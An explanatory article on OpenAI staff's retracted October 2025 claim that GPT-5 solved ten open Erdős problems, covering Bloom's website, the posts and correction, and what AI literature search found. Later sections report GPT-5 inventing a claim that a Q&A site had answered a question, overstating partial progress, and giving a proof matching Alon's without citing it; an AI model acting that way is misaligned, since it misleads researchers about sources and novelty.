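# OpenAI's Retracted Claim That GPT-5 Solved Open Erdős Problems (October 2025)

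## The Erdős problems website and what "open" means on it

In October 2025, staff at OpenAI announced that GPT-5, then the company's main language model, had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from erdosproblems.com, a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's questions and marks them as open or solved. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had only found published papers he did not know about, and the announcement was taken down amid ridicule. Much of the dispute was about what "open" means on Bloom's site and what it means to "find" a solution.

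### Erdős and his questions

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who worked mostly in number theory, the study of whole numbers, and combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging finite collections. He published more than 1,500 papers. For years at a time he lived out of a suitcase and stayed with friends, posing questions in papers and letters as he went. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* puts the number of these questions in the thousands. Many came with a cash prize, from $10 or $25 for a small question to thousands of dollars for one he thought hard or important. Since his death, a foundation has promised to keep paying the prizes.

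The name "Erdős problem" covers problems of very different standing. The unit distance problem of 1946, number 90 on Bloom's list, is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. It was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers, as *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes. Problem 397, by contrast, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

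Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, keeps a public record of AI work on the problems. He says their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Tao also warns against reading much into a problem's age, because when a question has been open for fifty years, the more likely explanation is often that nobody seriously tried to solve it.

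### Bloom's list

Students of Fan Chung put 170 of the graph theory problems online in 2010, according to the lecture slides *The problem solving legacy of Paul Erdos*, but for a long time nobody gathered all of Erdős's problems in one place. Bloom, who is now at the University of Manchester and works where number theory and combinatorics meet, found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. In early 2023 he started a list for his own use. He then put a couple of hundred problems on a website, using code that ChatGPT wrote, and half expected that nobody else would visit. He hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

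Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to choose the most sensible version. Bloom's entry for Problem 75 was misleading even though he had transcribed it accurately from one of Erdős's papers, because Erdős's wording was flawed. Feng and colleagues learned this from outside experts after their AI system had solved the problem as worded.

By 19 April 2024 the list held 589 problems, 159 of them solved, according to the MetaFilter user escabeche (2024) in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*. On 31 October 2025, shortly after OpenAI's announcement, it held 1,105, of which 685 were open, according to Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. The list has grown only slowly since then, to 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, with 645 open or unresolved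 (Willems, *Erdős problems in the AI era*).

These totals are a poor measure of how fast mathematicians solve Erdős problems, because Bloom also adds problems whose solutions he already knows. Status changes are more informative. Quanta Magazine counted 111 problems that moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of the 111 had been solved years earlier, and their labels changed because somebody rediscovered or verified an old proof. Correcting the site from the literature was therefore routine well before OpenAI's announcement.

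In August 2025 Bloom added comment threads at colleagues' suggestion, again using code from ChatGPT. Visitors could post references, partial arguments and objections under each problem. That autumn, a community formed in which amateurs traded arguments with professionals, including Tao.

### What the label means

Each problem has its own page, with a status, a history of known results and a discussion thread. An open problem is marked "This is open". In the December 2025 version of Erdős Problems, Bloom explains below this line that the status reflects his current belief and adds, "There may be literature on this problem that I am unaware of". He asks readers to do their own search before putting serious effort into a solution. He had already explained in October that "open" meant he had not seen a paper that solves the problem, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus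 for Hype*.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the two mathematicians who ran the GPT-5 searches, give a slightly different definition in their chapter of the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. They write that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. Under either definition, the label describes what somebody knows about the problem. A problem labeled open may also be partly solved. Problem 143, which carries a $500 prize, was still open in December 2025, although three mathematicians had already proved one of the two statements it asks about.

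Sawhney had learned how little the absence of a known solution can mean from the question that is now Problem 490. Take two sets A and B of whole numbers between 1 and N, and suppose that all the products ab, with a from A and b from B, are different. Every product is at most N², so the number of pairs, |A||B|, cannot exceed N². Erdős conjectured that it must in fact be smaller by a factor of about log N:

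$$|A||B| \le c\,\frac{N^2}{\log N}$$

for some constant c. Apart from the constant, nobody could hope for a better bound. Let A be all the numbers up to N/2 and B all the primes between N/2 and N. Each prime in B is larger than every number in A and so divides none of them, which means that no two products can coincide. For N = 20 this gives the numbers 1 to 10, the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, and forty different products. For large N it gives about N²/(4 log N).

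As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on this question and mentioned it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually found the answer in a 1976 paper by Endre Szemerédi, whose title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem. Choi had also publicly noted the solution in a review of one of Erdős's 1972 conference papers for the reviewing service Zentralblatt MATH, singling out this conjecture as "settled recently by Szemerédi".

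Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, recount the history of Problem 707, a $1,000 problem. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference between two members occurs twice. In a perfect difference set modulo v, every remainder from 1 to v − 1 occurs exactly once as a difference, as happens with {1, 2, 4} modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that one can always extend a finite Sidon set to a finite perfect difference set, and he repeated the conjecture in at least 16 papers published between 1976 and 1997. Marshall Hall Jr. had already published a counterexample, {−8, −6, 0, 1, 4}, in 1947.

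Hall's counterexample was overlooked even though it appeared in a famous journal and a well-known book of unsolved problems in number theory cites the paper two sentences before presenting the conjecture. Alexeev and Mixon had searched the literature and found their own counterexample before they came across Hall's by accident while looking for something else. No language model could find Hall's for them, even with heavy prompting that it existed.

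Other answers are hard to find because nobody ever connected them with Erdős. A passing remark in a 1981 paper settles Problem 1089, apparently without its authors realising it. The theorem behind the answer to Problem 515 is about subharmonic functions, a term Erdős's question doesn't use, and the paper never mentions him. Searching by problem number doesn't help with older work, since Bloom assigned the numbers himself. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* notes that solutions to minor questions are rarely worth submitting to a journal and that later work rarely cites them. Erdős himself resolved Problem 333 in a 1977 paper, but the site still listed it as open in December 2025.

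Nobody knows how many of the open labels are wrong, but the AI searches give a lower limit. Sawhney and Sellke found published solutions to ten problems. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, ran their system on the 700 problems then listed as open and found eight more that had already been solved in the literature. The total is 18 out of roughly 700, or between 2 and 3 per cent.

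The risk is much higher for a problem that an AI system has just solved. Feng and colleagues' system correctly solved eight problems, in whole or in part, without taking the solutions directly from a paper, and human checkers then found published solutions to three of the eight. The sample is small, but a higher risk makes sense because a problem that is easy to solve has probably been solved before.

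### Three meanings of "found a solution"

Someone who says GPT-5 "found a solution" to an open problem may mean that it found a published paper containing the answer. This requires searching the literature and recognising the answer when it appears. Szemerédi's proof of the conjecture in Problem 490, for example, was already published and could be found this way. Finding such a paper proves nothing new, though it can save a graduate student weeks of work on a solved problem.

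The report may also mean that the model deduced the answer from a known theorem that implies it but does not state it. Sawhney and Sellke give a small example from their work on Problem 750, which concerns infinite graphs (networks of points and links). Part of the question is whether a certain kind of graph exists in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that, in a suitable graph, all but a small fraction of any m points split into two groups with no links inside either group. The model then observed that the larger group must contain nearly half the points, which is what Erdős had asked for. This step is easy, but a conventional web search could not have supplied it.

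The most ambitious meaning is that the model proved a result for which a careful search finds no earlier published solution. Problem 848 came closest to this in the autumn of 2025. Sawhney and Sellke completed a proof using an idea from GPT-5 and earlier suggestions from three commenters on the site.

The boundaries are not sharp. Feng and colleagues classed Problem 652 as solved by their system, though they acknowledge that the solution follows immediately from results already in the literature. A proof classed as new also becomes a rediscovery if someone finds an older one, so Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. In *Erdosgate*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus writes that many people in October 2025 took OpenAI's phrase in its most ambitious sense, imagining original solutions to open problems.

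### The people and the model

The best-known version of the claim came from Kevin Weil. An OpenAI event notice, *Hybrid Event*, describes him as vice president of OpenAI for Science and previously the company's chief product officer. He went to graduate school to become a physicist but left for start-ups. When he announced his move to the science team, he wrote that he would also start working as an AI researcher under Sébastien Bubeck "to learn the craft". Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, was the first author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on GPT-4 that Marcus considers oversold.

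Sawhney and Sellke ran the searches. Sawhney was a mathematician at Columbia University who liked to browse Bloom's site for problems that looked too approachable to be open, and used to search Google for their solutions. Sellke had recently gone on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, and Sawhney later did the same.

By then GPT-5 could search the web and read the papers it found. Sawhney and Sellke gave it a link to or screenshot of a problem and told it to look for a solution despite the "open" label. They report no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. It could also translate and explain a proof written in German. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in his chapter of the same collection, also found that GPT-5 rarely invented references. He did not think language models were yet likely to produce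 the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

Language models could already prove smaller results. In August 2025 Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, on a recent paper about gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function by repeated downhill steps. The paper's first version proved that the method has a certain desirable property for steps up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. The model produced a correct proof for steps up to 1.5/L in about 17 minutes. By then, a second version of the paper, which Bubeck had not shown to the model, had reached 1.75/L, the best possible value. After results like this, a claim that GPT-5 had proved something new about an Erdős problem did not sound absurd.

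## The posts of October 2025, the correction and the backlash

### How the wording changed

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and stopped at Problem 339. Instead of searching Google, he entered the problem into ChatGPT and got a reference to a published solution. This went so well that he contacted Sellke, and the two began searching for more solutions, as Howlett (2026) recounts in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

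Bubeck described the find on X on 11 October, writing that GPT-5 Pro "is superhuman at literature search" and had just solved Problem 339 "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". Users of the programmers' forum Hacker News copied this post and several later ones into a discussion that survives on frontpage. eWeek dates Bubeck's post to 12 October. Both dates are correct, because the post's ID encodes a time of about 1:15 a.m. UTC on the 12th, when it was still the evening of the 11th in California.

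On Friday 17 October Sellke quoted Bubeck's post and reported that he and Sawhney had "pushed further on this". He wrote that, using thousands of GPT-5 queries, "we found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open". He listed the ten by number, along with eleven others on which GPT-5 had found significant partial progress. He did not say outright that the ten solutions were already in print. A careful reader could infer it from the word "this", which referred to Bubeck's post, or from a remark near the end crediting two other mathematicians with repairing an error in Erdős's paper on Problem 827.

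Within three hours, Weil had quoted Sellke's post and written that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that "these have all been open for decades."

| Date | Author | How the solutions came about | Status of the problems | Says that solutions already existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Bubeck | GPT-5 Pro "solved" one by "realizing" that somebody already had | "listed as open" | Yes |
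| 17 October | Sellke | "we found solutions", with thousands of queries | "listed as open" | Only through the post he quotes |
| 17 October | Weil | "GPT-5 just found solutions" | "previously unsolved", "open for decades" | No |

Sellke omitted the qualification from his own post, though it was in the post he quoted. Weil then changed "listed as open", which accurately described the problems' status on the website, to "previously unsolved", which was false. He also changed who was credited with the work by leaving out the mathematicians and their thousands of queries.

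The layout of X made this worse because the site shows a post with the one it quotes, but nothing further back. People who read Weil's post saw Sellke's underneath and had to click through to reach Bubeck's, the only one of the three that plainly described a literature search.

Bubeck posted again that Friday. The wording of this second post is harder to establish because he deleted it and most of the press quoted Weil instead. According to one Hacker News commenter, it opened by declaring that an AI revolution in science had officially begun. The Decoder reports that Bubeck used the phrase "found solutions", while Marcus quotes it as "found a solution". Marcus treats this post, which about 100,000 people viewed, as the source of the affair and does not mention Weil. Other OpenAI staff joined in, including Boris Power, who wrote of large breakthroughs.

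### Bloom's correction and the deletions

Bloom replied on X as the owner and maintainer of the site, calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems, and that his "open" label had meant only that he didn't know of any such papers. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, also quotes the end of his reply, where Bloom calls GPT-5's ability to search the literature useful and impressive enough already, with "no need to describe it as something it's not!"

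The Decoder, whose early report other outlets relied on, reported that Bloom complained of a "misinterpretation", while Nusca and eWeek both used the word "misrepresentation". The difference matters because a misinterpretation could be the reader's fault, whereas Bloom was objecting to how OpenAI's staff had described the result.

About three hours after Sellke's post, Weil told a critic on X that they were "totally right" and that he had "misunderstood @MarkSellke's original post, embarrassingly enough." He still thought the result "very cool", but said he had used the wrong words and would delete his post, since he believed it was too late to edit it. Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* confirms that he deleted it.

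Bubeck took down his Friday post the next day. He apologised but maintained that people had misunderstood him. Sellke's post and Bubeck's first one stayed up, and Hacker News users were still linking to them after the others were no longer up.

The following week Bubeck published a much longer post, which Marcus quotes in part. He began by conceding that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion". He said he had been excited about the way tools like GPT-5 could help researchers "navigate, connect, and understand our existing body of knowledge", and not about AI systems discovering new results on their own. At the end he returned to his 11 October line about solving a problem by realising that it was already solved. He had "obviously" meant it as tongue-in-cheek, but he now saw that the moment called for a more serious tone. This was an odd line to apologise for, because it made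 clear that the problem was already solved. The trouble came from the serious posts of 17 October.

Weil returned to the subject in a later interview, which The Decoder also covered. He argued that finding forgotten answers is often enough, because it stops researchers from "struggling on a problem that is already solved". Asked about groundbreaking discoveries by language models, he said, "I don't think models are there yet." He described OpenAI's mission in this area as accelerating science, which a good literature search can do without producing a new theorem.

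### Rivals, critics and the press

The two most quoted reactions came from competitors. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied to the OpenAI post with "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on Shakespeare's "hoist with his own petard", which describes a man blown up by his own bomb. The Decoder took LeCun to mean that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. TechCrunch's summary, reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), presents the line as a comment on the backlash.

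Hassabis and LeCun both worked for companies that were building rival models and had something to gain from OpenAI's embarrassment. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that DeepMind had announced an AI-assisted finding about cancer treatment the same week. That finding seemed genuine, which made OpenAI look worse by comparison. But neither man contributed any evidence. The case against OpenAI's claim rested on Bloom's explanation and then on Weil's admission.

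Yuchen Jin, a cofounder of the AI company Hyperbolic Labs, called for "better peer review" of claims that AI has discovered something in science or mathematics, as Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. When it announced a solution to an 80-year-old problem in May 2026, it also published supporting remarks from outside mathematicians. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* lists Bloom among them.

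Marcus was the harshest commentator. He did not believe Bubeck's explanation and wrote that he knew nobody who did. A friend had compared the claim to telling your girlfriend you have "figured out" a problem when you have only googled it. Marcus also blamed the people who took Bubeck at his word, since a claim this large needed checking before anyone repeated it. The episode reminded him of 2019, when OpenAI announced that a robot had "solved" the Rubik's cube. Marcus looked into that claim, found it misleading and asked for a correction, which he says the company refused to make. The comparison is fair about the loose use of "solved" but less fair about what came afterwards, because Weil admitted his error the same afternoon.

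Some of the press coverage was also inaccurate. In her Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) called the episode an "embarrassing blunder by the company's leading scientists" and took it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was looking less and less clear. She wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet "and regurgitated them as its own". Landymore likewise accused ChatGPT of copying somebody else's homework. Both were wrong to blame the model. It gave Sawhney a reference to somebody else's paper and did not pass the answer off as its own, and Bubeck's first post said that the solution was 20 years old. People at OpenAI later left out the original authors.

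Nusca was more measured. He wrote that GPT-5 had done "a fantastic job" of finding solutions other people had worked out, and that this made it a better search engine rather than the next Carl Friedrich Gauss.

In the hours before the correction, one Hacker News commenter heard from a number of people that the claim proved human-level AI had arrived or was close. The commenter complained that these people were hard to argue with because they could answer that a senior OpenAI executive surely knew more about it.

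### Misleading or misread?

Several commenters on Slashdot and Hacker News defended OpenAI by pointing out that Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found" solutions, which it had, and never that it had proved anything. But in the same sentence he called the problems "previously unsolved", which was wrong, as one Hacker News commenter objected, because their solutions had already been published.

Weil wrote that the ten problems had been open "for decades", which can only be a statement about the mathematics, because Bloom's list was less than three years old. That statement was wrong, since by Bubeck's own account somebody had solved Problem 339 two decades earlier. On their own, "unsolved" and "open" could be read more generously as shorthand for the label on Bloom's site, and in that sense the problems had been open until Sawhney and Sellke found the papers.

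The best defence came from a Hacker News commenter, who set out the three posts in order and argued that they were "at worst ambiguous" when read together. In the commenter's account, Bubeck had explained that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature, Sellke had extended Bubeck's one example to ten, and Weil was pointing to his colleagues' work. The commenter thought Weil had all three posts in mind and forgot that his readers would see only some of them, an easy and honest mistake that did not deserve a pile-on.

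Another commenter answered with Weil's own reply, in which Weil said that he had misunderstood Sellke's post, not that he had understood it and expressed himself badly. He therefore believed, at least for an hour or two, that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, and his readers understood his post as he meant it.

The same admission weakens the case for Sellke's post, even though every word of it was accurate. If a vice president at the same company could take "listed as open" to mean unsolved, a stranger could too. Outside Bloom's site, mathematicians normally use "open" to mean unsolved, and "listed as" gives little warning to anyone who doesn't know how the list works. One commenter who thought Weil's post plainly false still found his mistake understandable for this reason. But solving ten Erdős problems would have been so important that Weil should have checked first, which would not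 have been hard because Sellke and Bubeck were his colleagues.

A few people thought Bloom was partly to blame. One asked what use the list was if a search could settle its problems. Others replied that a community-run database is not the final authority on what mathematicians know, and that anyone announcing a breakthrough should look beyond it. Bloom had never vouched for the problems being unsolved, and he corrected the record himself.

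Unlike Weil, Bubeck can't have been confused, because he had written on 11 October that GPT-5 Pro was good at finding old solutions. The Decoder charges that he knew what the model had contributed and chose an ambiguous phrase anyway. His defenders can cite the 11 October post as evidence of good faith, since someone trying to pass off a literature search as a discovery would not usually announce beforehand that it was one. Carelessness explains his wording better than deceit. He may well have assumed that his followers remembered the post from six days earlier. But most of the 100,000 people who saw the second post had no reason to know about the first, and "found solutions" alongside an announcement of a revolution in science was bound to mislead them.

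## What GPT-5 had found, and what such a search is worth

On 20 November 2025, five weeks after the posts, Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, published their collection of case studies. Unlike the posts, it described the ten solutions accurately. Sawhney and Sellke presented them in a chapter called "Deep literature search" and put their new proof, of Problem 848, in a later chapter on new results.

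### How the search worked

Sawhney and Sellke ran GPT-5 on every problem then listed as open, nearly 700 in all. They used the same prompt each time, changing only the link or screenshot, and also asked for partial progress worth adding to the site. They could enter queries in ChatGPT or automate many at once through OpenAI's API and internal tools. GPT-5 also filtered the answers, and the two mathematicians checked the references themselves.

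The search used thousands of queries on fewer than 700 problems, or several per problem. Sawhney and Sellke still expect that anyone could have got similar results on a single problem with ordinary ChatGPT. Other people were already running searches and posting the results on Bloom's site.

The ten solved problems were numbers 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 883, 903, 1043 and 1079, although the solution to 883 covered only the second of its two parts. GPT-5 also found noteworthy partial results on ten others. Sellke's October post had counted eleven partial results, but for the eleventh, Problem 1041, GPT-5 had found a misprint in the problem's statement.

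Ten out of nearly 700 problems is about one in seventy, but Sawhney and Sellke needed only about a week. At the site's earlier rate, ten problems would have taken nearly two months to go from open to solved.

### Four of the finds

Problem 339 is about sets of whole numbers whose members can be added together to make every large enough number. The squares are such a set, because every whole number is a sum of at most four of them. If the sum must use exactly four different squares, 30 can still be made, as 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, but 7 cannot, because 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 repeats a 1. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether, for any such set, the numbers that can still be made under this kind of restriction must make up a non-vanishing fraction of all whole numbers.

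They posed the problem in a 100-page paper that contains many others and that about 700 later works cite. Anyone looking for the solution would have had to work out which of those works dealt with this problem, or guess the right search phrase. Visitors to Bloom's site had discussed the problem without finding the solution. GPT-5 Pro found it on the first query, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

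For Problem 515, the obstacle to the search was vocabulary. The problem concerns entire functions, which have a derivative at every point of the complex plane. Erdős asked whether, for every entire function f that is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every λ > 0. For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis is such a path, since the integral of e^(−λx) from 0 to infinity is 1/λ.

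GPT-5 found a 1984 paper about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function. The value of such a function at the centre of a circle is never greater than its average around the circle. (Sawhney and Sellke's chapter has this definition backwards.) When f is entire, λ log|f| is subharmonic, and putting it in place of F gives Erdős's integral:

$$e^{-\lambda \log|f(z)|} = |f(z)|^{-\lambda}$$

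Log|f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. GPT-5 also pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that settled this question. It later found a 256-page survey that had already mentioned the connection to Erdős's question, on page 27.

For the partial result on Problem 750, GPT-5 supplied the last step unprompted, by taking the larger of two groups of points. Erdős wanted a graph that needs infinitely many colours if no two linked points may share one. In the paper's example of such a graph, at least (1 − ε)m of any m points can be split into two groups with no links inside either. If m = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, at least 990 points can be split this way, so the larger group has at least 495. Erdős's question, with the same ε, asks for only (½ − ε)m unlinked points, or 490.

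Problem 1043 comes from a 1958 paper by Erdős and two coauthors that poses 15 other problems. It concerns the region of the complex plane where |f(z)| ≤ 1, for a polynomial f whose leading coefficient is 1. For f(z) = z, this region is a disc of radius 1, and its shadow on any straight line has length 2. The problem is whether every such region has a shadow of length at most 2 on some line.

Christian Pommerenke answered no in 1961, in a side remark between two theorems. He described a region, close in shape to a five-pointed star, whose every shadow is longer than 2.386. A short calculation agrees with his number. Let a star have five straight arms, evenly spaced, each of length 4^(1/5), or about 1.3195, which is the longest they can be if regions of this kind are to approximate the star closely. The star's shadow is always as long as that of the regular pentagon with the same five tips,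 and the shortest shadow of a regular pentagon is its height:

$$4^{1/5}\,(1+\cos 36^\circ) \approx 2.387$$

Most of the work behind the remark is in an earlier paper by Pommerenke, written in German. Even the review of the 1961 paper in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical reviews, overlooked the answer. Metz's *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can* quotes Bloom as saying of the German paper, "I never would have found it on my own." Bloom had objected strongly to the October announcement, but he called what GPT-5 had done "surprising and useful".

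### More than a search engine?

Bubeck made the same case after the correction. He acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only solutions already in the literature, but added, "I know how hard it is to search the literature" (TechCrunch, 2025). The four problems support his point, since each answer was hard to find for a different reason.

Sawhney and Sellke go further and write that GPT-5 had to apply "a genuine understanding of mathematics" to the papers. Their examples are weaker evidence for this, because the extra step in Problem 750 was easy and the survey already contained the connection for Problem 515. Still, an ordinary search engine could not have explained why the 1984 theorem applies to Erdős's question.

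Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American in February 2026 that it was a mistake to call a language model "just a search engine". He said a model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Since October, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search.

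The collection by Bubeck and colleagues includes a good example, unrelated to Erdős, of a search that led to new mathematics. Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, and four coauthors had proved that any convex set of points with d non-negative coordinates contains a subset of at most 2^(8d) points such that every other point in the set is, coordinate by coordinate, at most 32 times one of them. They wanted this result for a problem in statistics. Zhivotovskiy gave GPT-5 the theorem, which was not yet public, and asked for similar results.

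After eight minutes, GPT-5 pointed to a paper from 2000 on optimisation with several competing goals, a field that uses a different name for such covering sets. Zhivotovskiy writes that one could have mistaken the reference for a hallucination, but the connection was real. It prompted him and his coauthors to extend their theorem, and the extension improves on that field's classical bound whenever the set is convex.

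Gowers's experience was more mixed. He wanted to know whether a certain set of functions is compact, which roughly means that every infinite sequence from the set has a subsequence that converges to a limit in the set. In 22 seconds, GPT-5 gave him a proof using the Kolmogorov–Riesz lemma, which he had never heard of. He checked online that the lemma existed and estimated that GPT-5 had saved him one to three hours.

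One of his research students then noticed that the condition he had asked about was too strict to be useful. Gowers tried a weaker one, and GPT-5 quickly and confidently answered that the set was no longer compact, giving a sequence of functions as a counterexample. Gowers, a Fields medalist, was fooled at first. He began to doubt the answer only while writing up the episode, because he needed a single bound that held for the whole sequence.

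According to The Decoder, Tao thought in October 2025 that AI would be most useful in the near term for speeding up tedious work such as literature searches, with human experts reviewing the results. His view had changed little by March 2026, when OpenAI published an article about how he works. He credited AI with giving his papers more comprehensive references, but considered the models assistants rather than peers. OpenAI had an obvious interest in publishing this, though Tao had been saying similar things elsewhere.

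### What nobody measured

In their introduction, Bubeck and colleagues call GPT-5 "often uniquely effective" at literature search. Seven of the 14 authors, including Sellke, worked for OpenAI, and Sawhney joined later. Anyone can check the references, but these ties are a reason to want evidence that people would have done worse. The only evidence is anecdotes like Bloom's about the German paper. Nobody gave the same problems to specialists in the relevant fields and timed them, or paid graduate students to search the literature for a month.

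Sawhney and Sellke also don't report how many of GPT-5's suggestions they had to throw away, such as the partial results it overstated. They write that the references were generally accurate and easy to check, but without numbers a reader can't tell how much of their time the search took.

It was also unclear how much GPT-5 had missed. Two months later, Feng and colleagues' system found eight more existing solutions. Unless some of those eight problems were added to the list after October, GPT-5 had found little more than half of the existing solutions at most.

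Bloom, Tao and others soon began to report on the site when GPT-5 or another model had looked for a solution to a problem and found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in the literature. The same numbers can be used to estimate how strong this evidence is. Before the October search, at least 2 to 3 per cent of the open labels were wrong. Afterwards, at least eight of about 690 were wrong, or 1.2 per cent, so a failed search by GPT-5 roughly halved the already small risk that a problem was wrongly labelled open.

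Such a search can't find some answers because they aren't online. In January 2026 an AI model produced a proof for Problem 281, and a visitor to the site then noticed that the answer follows from a 1936 result combined with a theorem by Rogers. That theorem appears in print only in a few pages of a 1966 textbook, which doesn't seem to be online.

Other solutions are online, but searches still miss them. First Proof, a test of AI systems that began in February 2026, used ten questions that its organisers had solved without publishing the answers. They first tried the questions on language models to check that no answers were already in circulation. Scientific American reported that a solution to one of them was nevertheless soon found online. Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had contributed the question, had overlooked a partial proof on an archived copy of his website.

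Missing an earlier paper does the most harm to people who want to prove something new. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced an AI proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025 and learned within hours that Erdős himself had solved it in 1977. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search, saying he had "fallen for this twice now".

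### A proof without its source

Critics were wrong to accuse GPT-5 of copying other people's answers to the Erdős problems, but the accusation fits another case in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. In that case, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years.

The question is equivalent to one about graphs. Given n points, what is the smallest number of graphs on them such that every clique (two or more points together with all the links between them) shares an odd number of links with at least one of the graphs? For three points, one triangle is enough, because each pair shares one link with it and all three points together share three. For four points, one graph is not enough. It would have to contain every link, because otherwise some pair would share none with it. But then all four points together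 would share six links, an even number.

GPT-5 first insisted that the answer was about n. Among other bad arguments, it falsely claimed that one of the two had already asked this on a question-and-answer site and received that reply. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 graphs, rounded down, are necessary.

The proof represents a group of points with n variables, one for each point, equal to 1 if the point is in the group and 0 if it isn't. Requiring the group to share an even number of links with each of r graphs gives r quadratic equations modulo 2, and requiring an even number of points adds a linear one, so the degrees add up to 2r + 1. By the Chevalley–Warning theorem, the number of solutions is even whenever this total is less than n. The empty group is one solution, so there must be another, which is a clique that shares an even number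 of links with every graph. Ruling this out requires 2r + 1 to be at least n.

Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction that matches this bound, without GPT-5's help, and were excited to have an exact answer. They soon learned that Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, had posted the same result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. After learning of Alon's paper, they made a fresh query to GPT-5 Pro, and it found the paper.

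So the model could find the paper when asked what was known about the question, but did not mention it when asked for the answer. The proof was correct, so checking it would not have exposed the problem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also note in *From Solvers to Research* that computer verification alone doesn't show that a result is new. Anyone who gets a proof from a language model has to search separately for earlier ones.

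OpenAI itself had trouble with this in August 2026, when it announced ten results by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to experts in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of these results, on how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions, depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a complaint on Yeshiva's website, reports that a four-word Google search returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to its own paper.

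### How reliable the searches were in 2026

Language models still sometimes invented references. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), an account of writing a mathematics paper with AI, mentions a separate project in which some suggested references did not exist and others did not support the claims attached to them. Its remedy is to compare several AI systems and then search independently.

In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search succeeds. Three mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems from memory, and the team checked whether each tool's first 20 results included the exact theorem. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search found it 19.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 27.0 per cent. The team's own search engine, which indexes individual theorems instead of whole papers, found it 45.0 per cent of the time.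 Google, which can only return papers, found the right paper for 37.8 per cent of the descriptions.

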